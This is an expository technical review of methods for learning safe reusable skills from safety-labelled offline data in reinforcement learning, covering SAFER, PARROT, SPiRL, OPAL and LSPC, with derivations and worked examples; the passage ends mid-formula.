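# Safe skill spaces learned from safety-labelled offline data

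## How recorded behaviour becomes a set of reusable skills

Reinforcement learning trains a robot or a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This takes many attempts, and with a physical machine some of them break things or hurt people. One remedy is to learn first from offline data, which are sequences of states and actions recorded before training. A neural network can extract skills from these recordings. Skills are reusable pieces of behaviour that last for one action or a short sequence. The agent then learns a new task by choosing among the skills instead of commanding its motors directly. If the recordings also carry safety labels, which mark the steps that broke a safety constraint, the network can learn a set of skills that are mostly safe. The evidence so far comes from simulated robots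 and simulated driving.

*SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) motivates its method with a household robot that has to clean a dish with a sponge, set a cast-iron pot to boil and cut an apple. The robot can drop the sponge without harm, but if it drops the pot while cooking, somebody may get burned. The gripper opens in both cases, so a rule about gripper movements can't distinguish the safe drop from the dangerous one, and nobody can list in advance all the ways of misusing a pot or a knife. Success is much easier to check, for example by looking at whether the apple is in two halves. *SAFER* therefore assumes that somebody has annotated a large body of past behaviour for success and for safety violations, and that the agent must work out from those annotations alone what is unsafe in later tasks.

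### A decision process with violations

The usual formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process. In a state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Slack and colleagues add a violation function $\omega(s,a)$, which equals 1 if the action in that state leads to a violation and 0 otherwise. For a policy $\mu$, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in every state, two quantities then matter:

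$$\mathcal{R}_\mu(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\mu,s_0\Big],\qquad \mathcal{W}_\mu(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\omega(s,a)\,\big|\,\mu,s\big].$$

The goal is to maximize the expected return $\mathcal{R}_\mu$ while keeping $\mathcal{W}_\mu(s)\le\epsilon$ in each state. Since $\omega$ is either 0 or 1, $\mathcal{W}_\mu(s)$ is the probability that the policy's next action is a violation, and setting $\epsilon=0.05$ limits that probability to 5%.

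Much of the related work limits the total cost instead. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attaches a cost $c(s,a)$ to each step and requires the expected discounted sum of costs to stay below a threshold $\kappa$. With costs of 0 or 1, a per-state limit of $\epsilon$ implies a limit of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ on the total, which is 1 for $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The converse does not hold, because a policy with a total limit of 1 may incur all of its cost in one state, for instance by running the same red light on every trip.

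The per-state limit has a weakness of its own, which is that it looks only one action ahead. A car going too fast to stop before a wall has touched nothing yet. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, deal with this by asking whether a state is feasible, that is, whether any policy exists that satisfies the constraint at every future step. They write $h(s)\le 0$ for a state that satisfies the constraint and compute

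$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_{t}\,h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s,$$

the worst moment that lies ahead under the best available policy. The state is feasible if this value is at most zero. The speeding car is in an infeasible state well before the crash. Slack and colleagues have no such look-ahead in their constraint, so any foresight has to come from the labels, and in their experiments a label marks only the moment at which a robot arm touches a container.

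### Two ways to generate an action

Researchers turn recordings into skills with generative models, which are networks that convert random numbers into samples resembling the training data, in this case actions. The random input is a vector $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution (every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1), and the space of all such vectors is called the latent space. The skill decoder is the network that maps $z$, usually together with the current state, to an action or an action sequence. Two designs are common in this field, and their differences affect safety.

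A variational autoencoder trains the decoder $p_\theta(a\mid s,z)$ alongside an encoder $q_\phi(z\mid s,a)$, which takes a recorded action and returns a distribution over the latent vectors that could have produced it. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the recorded actions directly, but that means averaging over every possible $z$, which is intractable for a neural network. Training maximises a lower bound instead:

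$$\log p(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid s,z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation on the right measures reconstruction, which is how probable the decoder makes an action after the encoder has encoded it. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the standard normal $p(z)$. Without this term, the encoder could map the recorded actions to distant, isolated points, and a new $z$ would land in the gaps between them, where the decoder has not been trained. Many implementations multiply the divergence by a weight $\beta$ to balance the two terms. Koirala et al. and Keswani et al. both use this conditional form of the model, in which the networks also receive the state.

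A normalizing flow needs no separate encoder, because its decoder $a=f(z;s)$ is invertible: each action corresponds to exactly one $z$. The change-of-variables formula then gives the probability density of any action exactly:

$$p(a\mid s)=p_z\big(f^{-1}(a;s)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(a;s)}{\partial a}\right|.$$

For example, suppose the action is a steering angle $a$ in degrees, and the flow in the current state is $f(z)=3+0.5z$. Its inverse is $z=2(a-3)$, with derivative 2. An angle of 3 degrees corresponds to $z=0$, where the standard normal density is about 0.40, so the density of the angle is $0.40\times 2=0.80$. An angle of 4 degrees corresponds to $z=2$ and has density $0.054\times 2\approx 0.11$. The density doubles because the flow maps each interval of $z$ to an interval of angles half as wide, with the same probability. Training adjusts the flow until the recorded actions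 have high density.

A straight-line map like this one can only produce bell curves, so practical flows stack several layers. Each layer leaves part of the vector unchanged and uses it to compute a shift and a scale for the rest, which keeps the inverse and the determinant easy to compute. *Parrot* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) stacks four such layers and feeds an encoding of the camera image into each.

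A flow gives the exact density of each action, so training can directly lower the density of known unsafe actions, as SAFER does. An autoencoder gives only a bound on the density. A flow also has some $z$ for every action, which Singh and colleagues count as an advantage because the agent keeps full control. An autoencoder does not guarantee this, so it may lose useful actions altogether. Full control helps learning speed, but it also leaves dangerous actions within reach at the edge of the latent space. In the steering example, an angle of 6 degrees needs $z=6$ and has a density of about one hundred-millionth, so random sampling will practically never produce it, but an agent that finds reward there can pick $z=6$ on purpose.

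### A fixed decoder below, a learning policy above

Training has two stages. Engineers first fit the decoder to the offline data and freeze it. On the new task they train only a high-level policy $\pi(z\mid s)$, which picks a latent vector instead of a raw action. One step runs as follows:

1. The high-level policy reads the state $s$ and draws a vector $z$.
2. The frozen decoder computes the action $a=f(z;s)$.
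3. The environment returns a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
4. The learning algorithm updates the high-level policy from $(s,z,r,s')$, treating $z$ as though it were the action.

The reinforcement learning algorithm treats the decoder as part of the environment, so any method that handles continuous actions will work. Singh et al. and Slack et al. both use soft actor-critic, which trains the policy for high reward while keeping its choices somewhat random. Even before reinforcement learning begins, drawing $z$ at random makes a robot arm reach for objects, because the recordings contain that behaviour, whereas random motor commands make it flail.

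Two-level control is older than these models. In the options framework, a high-level policy chooses from a list of options, each consisting of a set of states where it may begin, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. A latent space replaces the list with a continuum. The method in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ayyagari, Ghosh and Dukkipati, 2024) builds on the options framework. It also learns an autoencoder over actions from offline data, but discards the decoder when the agent moves to a new task, because the new task may need different actions (in the paper's test, running backward after recordings of running forward). This is reasonable if only learning speed matters, but in a safe skill space it would remove the protection, which is in the decoder.

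### Origins in 2020 and 2021

The modern form of this structure goes back to three papers from autumn 2020, two of which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021. None used safety labels.

Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, introduced SPiRL, in which a skill is a sequence of $H$ actions. An autoencoder compresses the sequence into a vector with ten coordinates. The decoder does not look at the state, so the agent plays out all $H$ actions before it chooses again, whatever happens in the meantime. (They tried a decoder that does read the state and found later training less stable.) Their main addition was the skill prior $p(z\mid s)$, a separate network that predicts from the current state which skills the recordings contain there. On the new task the high-level policy maximises

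$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t,z_t)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(z\mid s_t)\,\|\,p(z\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward summed over the $H$ steps and $\alpha$ sets how tightly the prior holds the policy. In a simulated maze, with 85,000 recorded trajectories from smaller mazes, SPiRL was the only method tested that reached the goal. Skills drawn without the prior often led to collisions.

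SPiRL's recordings need no reward or task labels, which makes them easier to collect. But Pertsch and colleagues deliberately train the prior to cover every skill observed in a situation, so it also covers any harmful ones. They close by suggesting that skill priors learned from human demonstrations could keep exploration safe in applications such as driving, but this holds only as far as the demonstrators behaved safely.

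PARROT, the method of Singh and colleagues, applies a flow to single actions. A scripted controller produced 50,000 short trajectories of a simulated arm handling more than 50 everyday objects, and only those that ended in a successful grasp or rearrangement entered the dataset, so the model was not trained on failures. The paper lists safe exploration as future work. *CEIP* (2022), a later method that combines several flows, treats PARROT as the special case with a single flow.

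Ajay, Kumar and colleagues (2020) returned to sequences in *OPAL*. They compress ten steps into eight numbers, but their decoder receives the state at every step, so it can react within a skill. They also showed that the high-level policy can learn offline. The encoder assigns a vector $z$ to each recorded stretch, and an existing offline algorithm, conservative Q-learning, then learns which $z$ to choose. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a large maze, its success rate rose from 14.9% with conservative Q-learning alone to 70.3% with skills. In a medium maze it rose from 53.7% to 81.1%. Most of the gain came from the length of the skills, and with one-step skills the results were about the same as for conservative Q-learning alone. The method fine-tunes the decoder on the relabelled data for offline learning but keeps it fixed for online learning.

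They describe their skills as separating behaviours that the data support from unsupported ones. This is useful because a network's predictions are least reliable for out-of-distribution actions, meaning those unlike its training data. But a behaviour can be well supported by the data and still be dangerous.

Many variants followed. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) lists several, including ASPiRe, which learns a separate prior from each dataset and weights them, and SkiMo, which plans ahead with a model of what each skill will do. *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the skills frozen but also reuses the recordings to train the high-level policy, filling in the missing rewards with optimistic estimates. These estimates draw the agent towards whatever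 it has not tried. This worked well across 42 simulated tasks with rare rewards, but it is close to the opposite of what one would want where an untried action could be dangerous, such as touching a hot pot.

### What the agent knows on the new task

SAFER keeps the two-level structure but labels every recorded state-action pair for whether it was a violation and whether it belonged to a successful attempt. On the new task, the agent gets only a sparse reward that depends on whether it has completed the task, and no violation function. The simulator does report violations, but Slack and colleagues only count them and update the policy from reward alone. The agent therefore learns about harm only from the old data, unless a violation on the new task, such as an arm knocking against a container, also lowers its reward.

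Later methods relax different parts of this arrangement. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) reuses SPiRL's encoder, decoder and prior but lets the agent observe violations on the new task. Each violation ends the attempt and becomes a training example for a risk predictor, a classifier that estimates how likely a given skill is to cause harm in a given state. The predictor's errors can therefore be corrected, but only through further violations. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) uses no violation labels. It starts from different users' preferences between pairs of recorded behaviours, and assumes that the users have different goals but all dislike unsafe behaviour. The new task's reward again ignores safety, and the skills stay frozen.

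Koirala et al. and Keswani et al. study a setting with no new task. Their agent learns a single task from a fixed dataset that records its rewards and costs, without practising in the environment. Their methods for shaping and restricting a latent space can carry over to reusable skills, but they do not test whether a space learned on some tasks stays safe on another.

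## Training the skill space on safe and unsafe examples

The simplest way to use safety labels is to delete the steps that broke the constraint and train the skill model on the rest. Slack and colleagues tried this with PARROT, the flow model of Singh and colleagues, training it only on safe steps from successful attempts. They then measured the likelihood (probability density) it assigned to state-action pairs from held-out recordings of a grasping task. PARROT assigned high likelihood to unsafe pairs, while SAFER, which also trains on unsafe steps, assigned them much lower likelihood.

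This matters because the agent tries likely actions first. Singh and colleagues start the high-level policy as a standard normal distribution, so at first the agent just samples from the skill model. If the model assigns a dangerous action high probability, the agent will soon try it, and Slack and colleagues did see PARROT's violations spike early in training on new tasks.

### How a model of safe behaviour comes to favour unsafe actions

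Maximum-likelihood training scores a model only by the density it puts on the training points, so the score does not depend on where the rest of the probability goes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) give a short proof of this in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. Given any bounded density and any finite set of points outside the training data, one can construct a second density that matches the first in tiny balls around the training points and moves the remaining probability into tiny balls around the outside points. The second density can be made arbitrarily high at the outside points. Both densities get the same training score, so the network's architecture determines which one training finds.

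Flows trained on images can assign higher likelihoods to images unlike their training data. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on celebrity photographs, it assigned a higher likelihood to a random celebrity photograph than to a random picture of a house number only about 6% of the time. The flow's layers had learned to predict each pixel from its neighbours, which works on any smooth picture. A better fit to the training data may not fix this. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites work showing that the effect can arise even in a model that estimates its training distribution perfectly.

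Slack and colleagues cite this literature to explain PARROT's failure, but it fits their case only loosely. Their flow models motor commands, which are short lists of numbers for an arm with five degrees of freedom and a gripper, and have no neighbouring pixels. The camera image enters only as a condition. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a more comparable test on tables of particle-physics measurements, with 15 and 50 columns. The flow ranked the class it had trained on above the other class 71% to 88% of the time, so the ranking was usually correct, but the two classes overlapped considerably.

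For a robot arm, overlap between the learned density and unsafe commands is enough to cause trouble. Such overlap is to be expected because the command that lifts an object clear of a container may differ by only a few millimetres of travel from one that scrapes the container's wall, and a smooth density fitted to the first will also cover the second. Some camera images may also occur only in unsafe recordings. A flow trained on the filtered data has never received these images as input, so its training does not determine how it responds to them.

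The hold-out comparison measures density at individual recorded actions, which only indirectly indicates how often an agent that samples $z$ will act unsafely. That risk depends on how much of the latent space leads to unsafe actions. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) points out that a region of very high density can contain almost no probability if it is small enough, which is why image models never generate the out-of-distribution images to which they assign high density.

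If safe data alone do not determine the density of unsafe actions, the obvious remedy is to train on unsafe examples too. Slack and colleagues advise against running an unsafe policy in the real world to get them, and recommend the method only where such data already exist or a simulator can produce them. They collected a million steps in simulation over 40 tasks, using a scripted controller with random noise added to its movements. In each task, the arm had to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides.

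### A variable for what is unsafe in the present situation

A single camera image often doesn't show what makes an action dangerous. For example, the gripper may hide a container wall that was visible a second earlier. SAFER therefore gives the decoder a second latent vector, the safety variable $c$, in addition to the $z$ that the high-level policy picks. A network infers $c$ from a sliding window $\Lambda$ of recent states. For driving, Slack and colleagues suggest that $c$ could hold the positions of other vehicles.

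A convolutional network turns each 48 by 48 pixel image into a vector. A transformer takes the vectors for a window of 16 states and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution $q_\rho(c\mid\Lambda)$ over the eight coordinates of $c$. Until an attempt has 16 states, zeros fill the rest of the window. The flow conditions on $c$ as well as the state $s$, so the density of an action is $p_\phi(a\mid s,c)$.

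For safe actions, training maximises the same kind of lower bound that a variational autoencoder uses, with $c$ as the hidden quantity:

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim q_\rho(c\mid\Lambda)}\big[\log p_\phi(a\mid s,c)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\rho(c\mid\Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\big),$$

where $p(c)$ is a fixed prior distribution. There is a difference from an ordinary autoencoder, though. An autoencoder's encoder reads the action it is supposed to encode, so it is of no use when the agent has to generate a new one. SAFER's encoder reads only states, and the agent keeps using it on the new task, with $c$ fixed at its mean. The divergence term therefore doesn't have to prepare the decoder for random draws from the prior. It limits how much information about the window can pass into $c$.

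The window contains images but no labels, and nothing so far makes $c$ encode safety in particular. It could just as well encode which object is in the container. Any connection with safety has to come from the treatment of unsafe actions.

### From a limit on unsafe actions to a training objective

Slack and colleagues begin with a constraint. Let $a_u$ be a recorded unsafe action and $\delta$ a ceiling on its density. The model should keep $a_u$ below the ceiling for nearly all values of $c$:

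$$\max_{\rho,\phi,\xi}\;\mathcal{E}-\lambda'\xi\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{c\sim q_\rho}\big(p_\phi(a_u\mid s,c)>\delta\big)\le\xi.$$

This is a chance constraint, meaning it may fail with a small probability $\xi$. The penalty for each unit of $\xi$ is $\lambda'$.

Slack and colleagues write $\epsilon$ for both this ceiling and the limit on violations in the formal model of the task, but the ceiling applies to a density, while the limit applies to the probability that the next action is a violation. A density must be multiplied by the width of the unsafe region to give a probability. In the earlier steering example, an angle of 4 degrees had density 0.11. If every angle between 3.9 and 4.1 degrees is unsafe, the probability of a violation is about $0.11\times0.2$, or 2%.

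At the optimum $\xi$ is exactly the probability in the constraint, since any larger value would cost more for nothing. The constraint can therefore move into the objective as a penalty of $\lambda'$ times that probability. Such a penalty is hard to optimise by gradient steps, because a small change in the density usually leaves it on the same side of the ceiling and the penalty doesn't respond. Slack and colleagues get round this with the Markov inequality. A quantity that is never negative and averages 0.02 can exceed 0.1 in at most a fifth of cases, and in general

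$$\mathbb{P}_c\big(p_\phi(a_u\mid s,c)>\delta\big)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\big[p_\phi(a_u\mid s,c)\big]}{\delta}.$$

Putting the right-hand side in place of the probability can only make the penalty larger. The result, with $\lambda=\lambda'/\delta$, is a true lower bound on the constrained problem:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\log p_\phi(a\mid s,c)-\lambda\,p_\phi(a_u\mid s,c)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\rho(c\mid\Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

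In the last step Slack and colleagues replace the density of the unsafe action by its logarithm, "for better numerical stability", and arrive at the objective they actually train:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\log p_\phi(a\mid s,c)-\lambda\log p_\phi(a_u\mid s,c)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\rho(c\mid\Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

Training raises the likelihood of safe actions and lowers that of unsafe ones. This makes it useful for $c$ to carry information about danger, because a decoder given the wall's location can lower the density of scraping the wall without also lowering the density of the safe lift.

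### What the logarithm changes

This last expression is not a lower bound, although Slack and colleagues call it one. The logarithm of a positive number is smaller than the number, so the replacement shrinks the penalty and raises the objective above the bound they had just established. In the constrained problem, the penalty lies between 0 and $\lambda'$, and the objective can never exceed $\mathcal{E}$. With the logarithm, the penalty becomes a bonus when the density falls below 1. The bonus is $13.8\lambda$ at a density of $10^{-6}$ and $27.6\lambda$ at $10^{-12}$, and it grows without limit as the density approaches zero.

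The versions with and without the logarithm push an unsafe action in the same direction, which could be used to defend the step, but the strength of the push is very different. The gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so without the logarithm the push fades as the action's density falls, and at $10^{-6}$ it has practically stopped. The logarithm removes the factor $p$. In a flow, the push can then even grow as the action moves further out in the latent space, because the log-density contains the term $-z^2/2$, which gets steeper there.

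Researchers who try to make language models forget particular texts have had the same problem. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that when training minimises a log-likelihood, the gradient stays the same size even on examples the model has already forgotten. In its experiments, the general usefulness of models trained this way quickly dropped to zero.

Slack and colleagues noticed the instability, so they clip the gradients, which caps the size of each update, and freeze the unsafe term if it starts to diverge. This makes training possible, but the trained network then does not maximize the stated objective, and the result depends on when the term was frozen. Kirichenko and colleagues had used a cleaner method in a similar experiment: they lowered the log-likelihood of each unwanted example only until it reached a fixed floor.

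Training sometimes diverged with the Adam optimiser, a common default, and did so less often with plain gradient descent with momentum. It was also more stable when $c$ had eight coordinates than when it had more. Slack and colleagues also tried treating $c$ as an ordinary vector, with no random draw and no divergence term. Training quickly diverged across a sweep of flow sizes, learning rates and values of $\lambda$. They conclude that the probabilistic treatment is necessary, but the test removed the random draw and the divergence term together, so it doesn't show which of them matters.

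A possible reason is that with an unrestricted $c$, the network could take a shortcut by learning to recognise windows from unsafe recordings and sending $c$ to some remote value, where the flow gives low density to any action. That would drive the unsafe term towards minus infinity without the decoder learning which action was wrong. The divergence term discourages this by penalising remote values. The pseudo-code casts some doubt on this explanation. It applies the divergence term to both safe and unsafe windows, but as printed it draws the $c$ for an unsafe action from the window of a safe recording. If this is not a misprint, the decoder evaluates each unsafe action in the context of a different situation, and $c$ has little chance of learning to represent danger.

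### The density that the objective favours

Slack and colleagues do not work out which density their objective would produce if the network could represent any density at all. The calculation is short. Fix a state and a value of $c$, and let $q_{\text{safe}}(a)$ and $q_{\text{unsafe}}(a)$ be the distributions of the recorded safe and unsafe actions there. Leaving aside the divergence term, which does not involve the decoder, training maximises

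$$\sum_a\big[q_{\text{safe}}(a)-\lambda\,q_{\text{unsafe}}(a)\big]\log p(a)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_a p(a)=1.$$

Call the bracket the weight of the action. Among actions with positive weight, the usual Lagrange-multiplier argument makes $p(a)$ proportional to the weight. For an action with negative weight, lower is always better. Strictly speaking there is then no maximum, because the sum goes to infinity as that $p(a)$ goes to zero. With a floor under $p$, the actions with negative weight sit on the floor and the others share the rest. As the floor goes to zero, the solution becomes

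$$p^*(a)=\frac{\max\big(q_{\text{safe}}(a)-\lambda\,q_{\text{unsafe}}(a),\,0\big)}{\sum_{a'}\max\big(q_{\text{safe}}(a')-\lambda\,q_{\text{unsafe}}(a'),\,0\big)}.$$

This formula is known from work outside robotics. *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection* (Schmier, Koethe and Straehle, 2022) proved it for $\lambda=1$ and confirmed it with a flow trained on two overlapping bell curves. *Contrastive Normalizing Flows for Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Estimation* (Elsharkawy and Kahn, 2025) derived it for any positive weight, to separate Higgs boson decays from other particle collisions.

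Suppose an arm holding an object in a container has three possible actions, and the recordings contain them in the proportions below. The last four columns are calculated from the formula. Slack and colleagues tried $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and $\lambda=10^{-5}$.

| Action | Safe data | Unsafe data | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=10^{-5}$ | $\lambda=10^{-4}$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift straight up | 60% | 10% | 60% | 60.0001% | 60.0014% | 83.3% |
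| Lift at a slant | 40% | 30% | 40% | 39.9999% | 39.9986% | 16.7% |
| Drag sideways | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the values of $\lambda$ that Slack and colleagues tried, the unsafe data have almost no effect. The sideways drag never occurs in the safe data, so it would have probability zero even without the unsafe examples. The slanted lift makes up nearly a third of the unsafe data, but its probability falls by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. At $\lambda=10^{-4}$, an action is removed altogether only if it is at least 10,000 times as common in the unsafe data as in the safe data. If the two sets are equally large, an action that led to a violation in 999 of 1,000 recordings keeps 90% of its weight.

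Elsharkawy and Kahn used $\lambda$ values of 0.5 and 2, and report that higher values reject more of the unwanted class but also remove more of the wanted one. The formula has a sharp edge where the weight reaches zero, and the usual flow layers, which favour smooth functions, became unstable there. Elsharkawy and Kahn added other kinds of layers and stopped the loss from falling below $-50$. Without such a limit, the flow could learn to reject everything, because the loss term for unwanted examples fell towards minus infinity faster than the term for wanted examples could offset it.

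*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty by training on good and bad demonstrations with a different objective, a difference of two Kullback-Leibler divergences. This objective is convex as long as the bad data have less weight than the good, so every local optimum is global. SAFER's objective has no such threshold for an unrestricted density, because a single action that occurs only in the unsafe data makes the objective unbounded, however small $\lambda$ is.

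In the table, the slanted lift is safe in some recordings and unsafe in others. If the label depends only on the true state and the action, the image must be missing part of the state. In this case, the safety variable $c$ can do more than $\lambda$. Suppose half of the safe recordings come from wide containers, where 80% of lifts are slanted, and half from narrow ones, where all lifts are straight. Together they give the table's 60% straight and 40% slanted lifts. A decoder that can infer the width from $c$ will give the slanted lift probability zero in a narrow container, and it can learn this from the safe data alone. This agrees with the poor results Slack and colleagues got when they removed $c$.

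Optimising the objective doesn't guarantee that every safe action will be far more likely than any unsafe one, though the argument for SAFER's latent bound assumes this holds at the optimum. Under the formula, an action's likelihood rises with its frequency in the data, so a safe manoeuvre that appears once in the recordings can be less likely than a slanted lift that often scrapes the wall.

### Why a tiny weight can still have an effect

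The hold-out comparison shows a clear difference between SAFER and PARROT, even though the formula, taken at face value, implies that SAFER's unsafe term is nearly useless. Part of the difference may be due to $c$, which PARROT lacks. But on new tasks, the same network trained without the unsafe term also committed more violations than SAFER in all six tests, though SAFER was also helped by its latent bound there.

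The most likely explanation is that a real network cannot represent every density. An unrestricted density would be zero everywhere outside the safe data, but a smooth flow assigns some density to the scraping movements next to the safe lift, and to images it has never received. The safe examples barely constrain the density there, so even a weak influence from the unsafe examples can change it. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so many unsafe examples have no safe example with the same image to counteract them.

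The logarithm probably matters here as well. With $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and gradients of equal size, the unsafe term would contribute as much over all 500,000 training steps as the safe term does in 50. At that weight, the unsafe term seems able to have a visible effect only if its push does not fade and grows as an unsafe action moves outward. If so, the step that breaks the derivation also makes the method work, and the gradient clipping and the freeze help determine how far the effect goes. Slack and colleagues mention no differences between their two values of $\lambda$, which would be odd if $\lambda$ controlled the strength of the effect as the constrained problem suggests.

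Relying on the network to fill the gaps is risky because it may not generalise to other kinds of danger. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to give high likelihood to one image collection and low likelihood to another. The flow separated the two cleanly, but it gave a third collection, absent from training, about the same likelihood as the first. Schmier and colleagues trained a flow to recognise deer. With a broad collection of images as negative examples, it ranked a deer above an animal or vehicle from the other classes 96.7% of the time. With only horses as negatives, the figure fell to 93%, slightly worse than for a flow trained on deer alone. SAFER's negative examples are also all of one kind, an arm touching a container.

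## Shaping the latent space with estimated costs

SAFER's labels mark only the step at which a violation happens. If a driver speeds up towards a queue of stopped cars and crashes three seconds later, the acceleration is labelled safe, and the model learns to imitate it. An alternative is to estimate how much cost will follow each recorded action and use this estimate to shape the generative model.

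LSPC (Koirala and colleagues) and FOCAL (Keswani and colleagues) both work this way. Each learns a single task from a fixed dataset, with one latent vector per action, so neither shows whether skills transfer safely to a new task. Koirala and colleagues came closer to testing this in a driving experiment, where they moved trained agents to other road layouts and traffic densities without retraining. Costs stayed below all the limits they used, but the task was still to drive to a destination, and they did not train a new policy on top of the decoder.

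### Estimating the cost that follows an action

LSPC trains two kinds of network, called critics, to predict cost. $Q_c(s,a)$ estimates the discounted sum of costs that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $V_c(s)$ gives a single figure for the state. Both learn from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a cost $c$ and the next state $s'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q=\mathbb{E}\big[(c+\gamma V_c(s')-Q_c(s,a))^2\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_V=\mathbb{E}\big[L_\xi\big(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a)\big)\big],$$

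where $L_\xi(u)=|\xi-\mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$ and $\xi=0.7$. The first loss carries costs backwards through the recordings. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash of cost 1 that has become unavoidable adds about 0.90 to the estimate for an action ten steps earlier. Neither loss needs a value for an action that is missing from the data, where the networks would be guessing.

The second loss is asymmetric. It multiplies the squared error by 0.7 when $V_c$ is above $Q_c$ and by 0.3 when it is below, so $V_c$ settles below the average for the recorded actions. Koirala and colleagues say that this discourages underestimation of costs, but the formula as printed encourages it. Keswani and colleagues use an equivalent loss and correctly describe its result as a lower estimate, close to the cost of the more careful recorded actions. The asymmetry still seems to help, since the reward-seeking version of LSPC incurred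 higher costs with a symmetric loss. A likely reason is that $Q_c$ then estimates the cost of an action followed by ordinary behaviour, whereas with the asymmetric loss it estimates the cost of an action followed by careful behaviour, and so singles out the actions that careful driving afterwards can't repair. LSPC separately guards against underestimation by training two $Q_c$ networks and using the higher estimate.

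### Imitating costly actions less

The estimates enter training as a weight on the autoencoder's usual lower bound:

$$\max_{\alpha,\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[e^{\lambda(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a))}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\alpha}\big[\log p_\beta(a\mid s,z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\alpha(z\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the parameters of the encoder and decoder. This method of learning a policy is called advantage-weighted regression. With $\lambda=2$, the value Koirala and colleagues use, an action that costs 0.5 less than the estimate for its state gets a weight of 2.7, and one that costs 0.5 more gets 0.37.

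If the model could represent any distribution, the optimum would be easy to write down. Let $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ be the share of each action in the recordings. Maximising a weighted log-likelihood makes the learned probability proportional to the share times the weight, and $V_c(s)$ cancels because it is the same for every action in the state:

$$p^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}.$$

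Take a driver approaching a red light, with the three actions below. The last four columns follow from the formula.

| Action | Estimated cost | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 20% | 50.1% | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Keep speed | 1 | 50% | 46.1% | 25.2% | 4.4% |
| Speed up | 3 | 30% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 0.001% |

The weight is never negative, so LSPC, unlike SAFER, has no term that can go to minus infinity. $\lambda$ also has a visible effect at ordinary values. When Koirala and colleagues tried 1, 2 and 4 on two simulated tasks, the conservative version of LSPC stayed within the cost limit at all three values, and higher values usually reduced its reward.

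The weights also depend on how actions compare within a state. If every recorded action in a state leads to a cost, deleting the unsafe actions leaves the model with no data for that state, while LSPC still learns to prefer the least costly ones. For the MetaDrive driving tasks, however, Koirala and colleagues set the weight to zero wherever the cost value exceeds 0.02, which in effect deletes some of the data.

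A weighted likelihood, like training on safe steps alone, does little to stop the decoder from producing actions whose weight is close to zero. SAFER does lower the probability of such actions. LSPC instead relies on keeping $z$ near the centre of the latent space, where the decoder was trained most.

### A second encoder that looks for reward

Nothing so far makes the agent pursue the task. Koirala and colleagues get their conservative version by drawing $z$ at random from near the centre. For the reward-seeking version they add a second encoder $\mu_\delta(z\mid s)$, which reads only the state and outputs a distribution over latent vectors. With reward critics $Q_r$ and $V_r$, it minimises

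$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[-e^{\zeta(Q_r(s,a)-V_r(s))}\log p_\beta(a\mid s,z)\Big],\qquad z\sim\mu_\delta(\cdot\mid s),$$

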